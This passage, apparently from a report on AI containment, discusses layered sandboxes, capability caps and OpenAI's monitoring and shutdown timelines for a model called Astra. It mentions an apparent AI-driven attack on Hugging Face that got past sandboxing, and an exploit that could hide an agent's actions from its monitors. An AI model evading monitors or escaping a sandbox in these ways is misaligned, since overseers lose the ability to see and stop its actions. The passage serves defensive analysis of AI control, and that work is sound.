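Capability limits and stronger sandboxes can support each other. Capping a system's attempts is more useful if defenders have already removed the easily found vulnerabilities, and a sandbox is easier to check if the system can reach only a few parts of it. Babcock and colleagues recommend using several different barriers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the whole system, and alarms that detect attempts to get past them. OpenAI similarly says the Hugging Face attack showed "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone".

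OpenAI now makes its requirements stricter as models become more capable. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. For Astra, it extended this monitoring to every use that involves tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company used isolated test environments during Astra's development and restricted the model's access to networks and tools.

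OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when the monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity, so a model could continue for about an hour after detection. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so stopping it after an hour would have prevented most of it.

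Such rules can come too late because developers often measure an ability only after a model has acquired it. OpenAI added some of its requirements for Astra on August 7, when the model already existed. Clymer and colleagues suggest forecasting abilities from the amount of computing used in training, but a particular skill can grow quickly, as it did between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It would be safer to build the sandbox for the most capable model that training might plausibly produce.

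The protection from several layers also depends on whether they fail independently. If three layers each fail once in a hundred attacks, and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million. If a single flaw defeats two of them, an attacker who finds it has only the third left to get past, so all three fail together more often. The Straits Times reports that the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.
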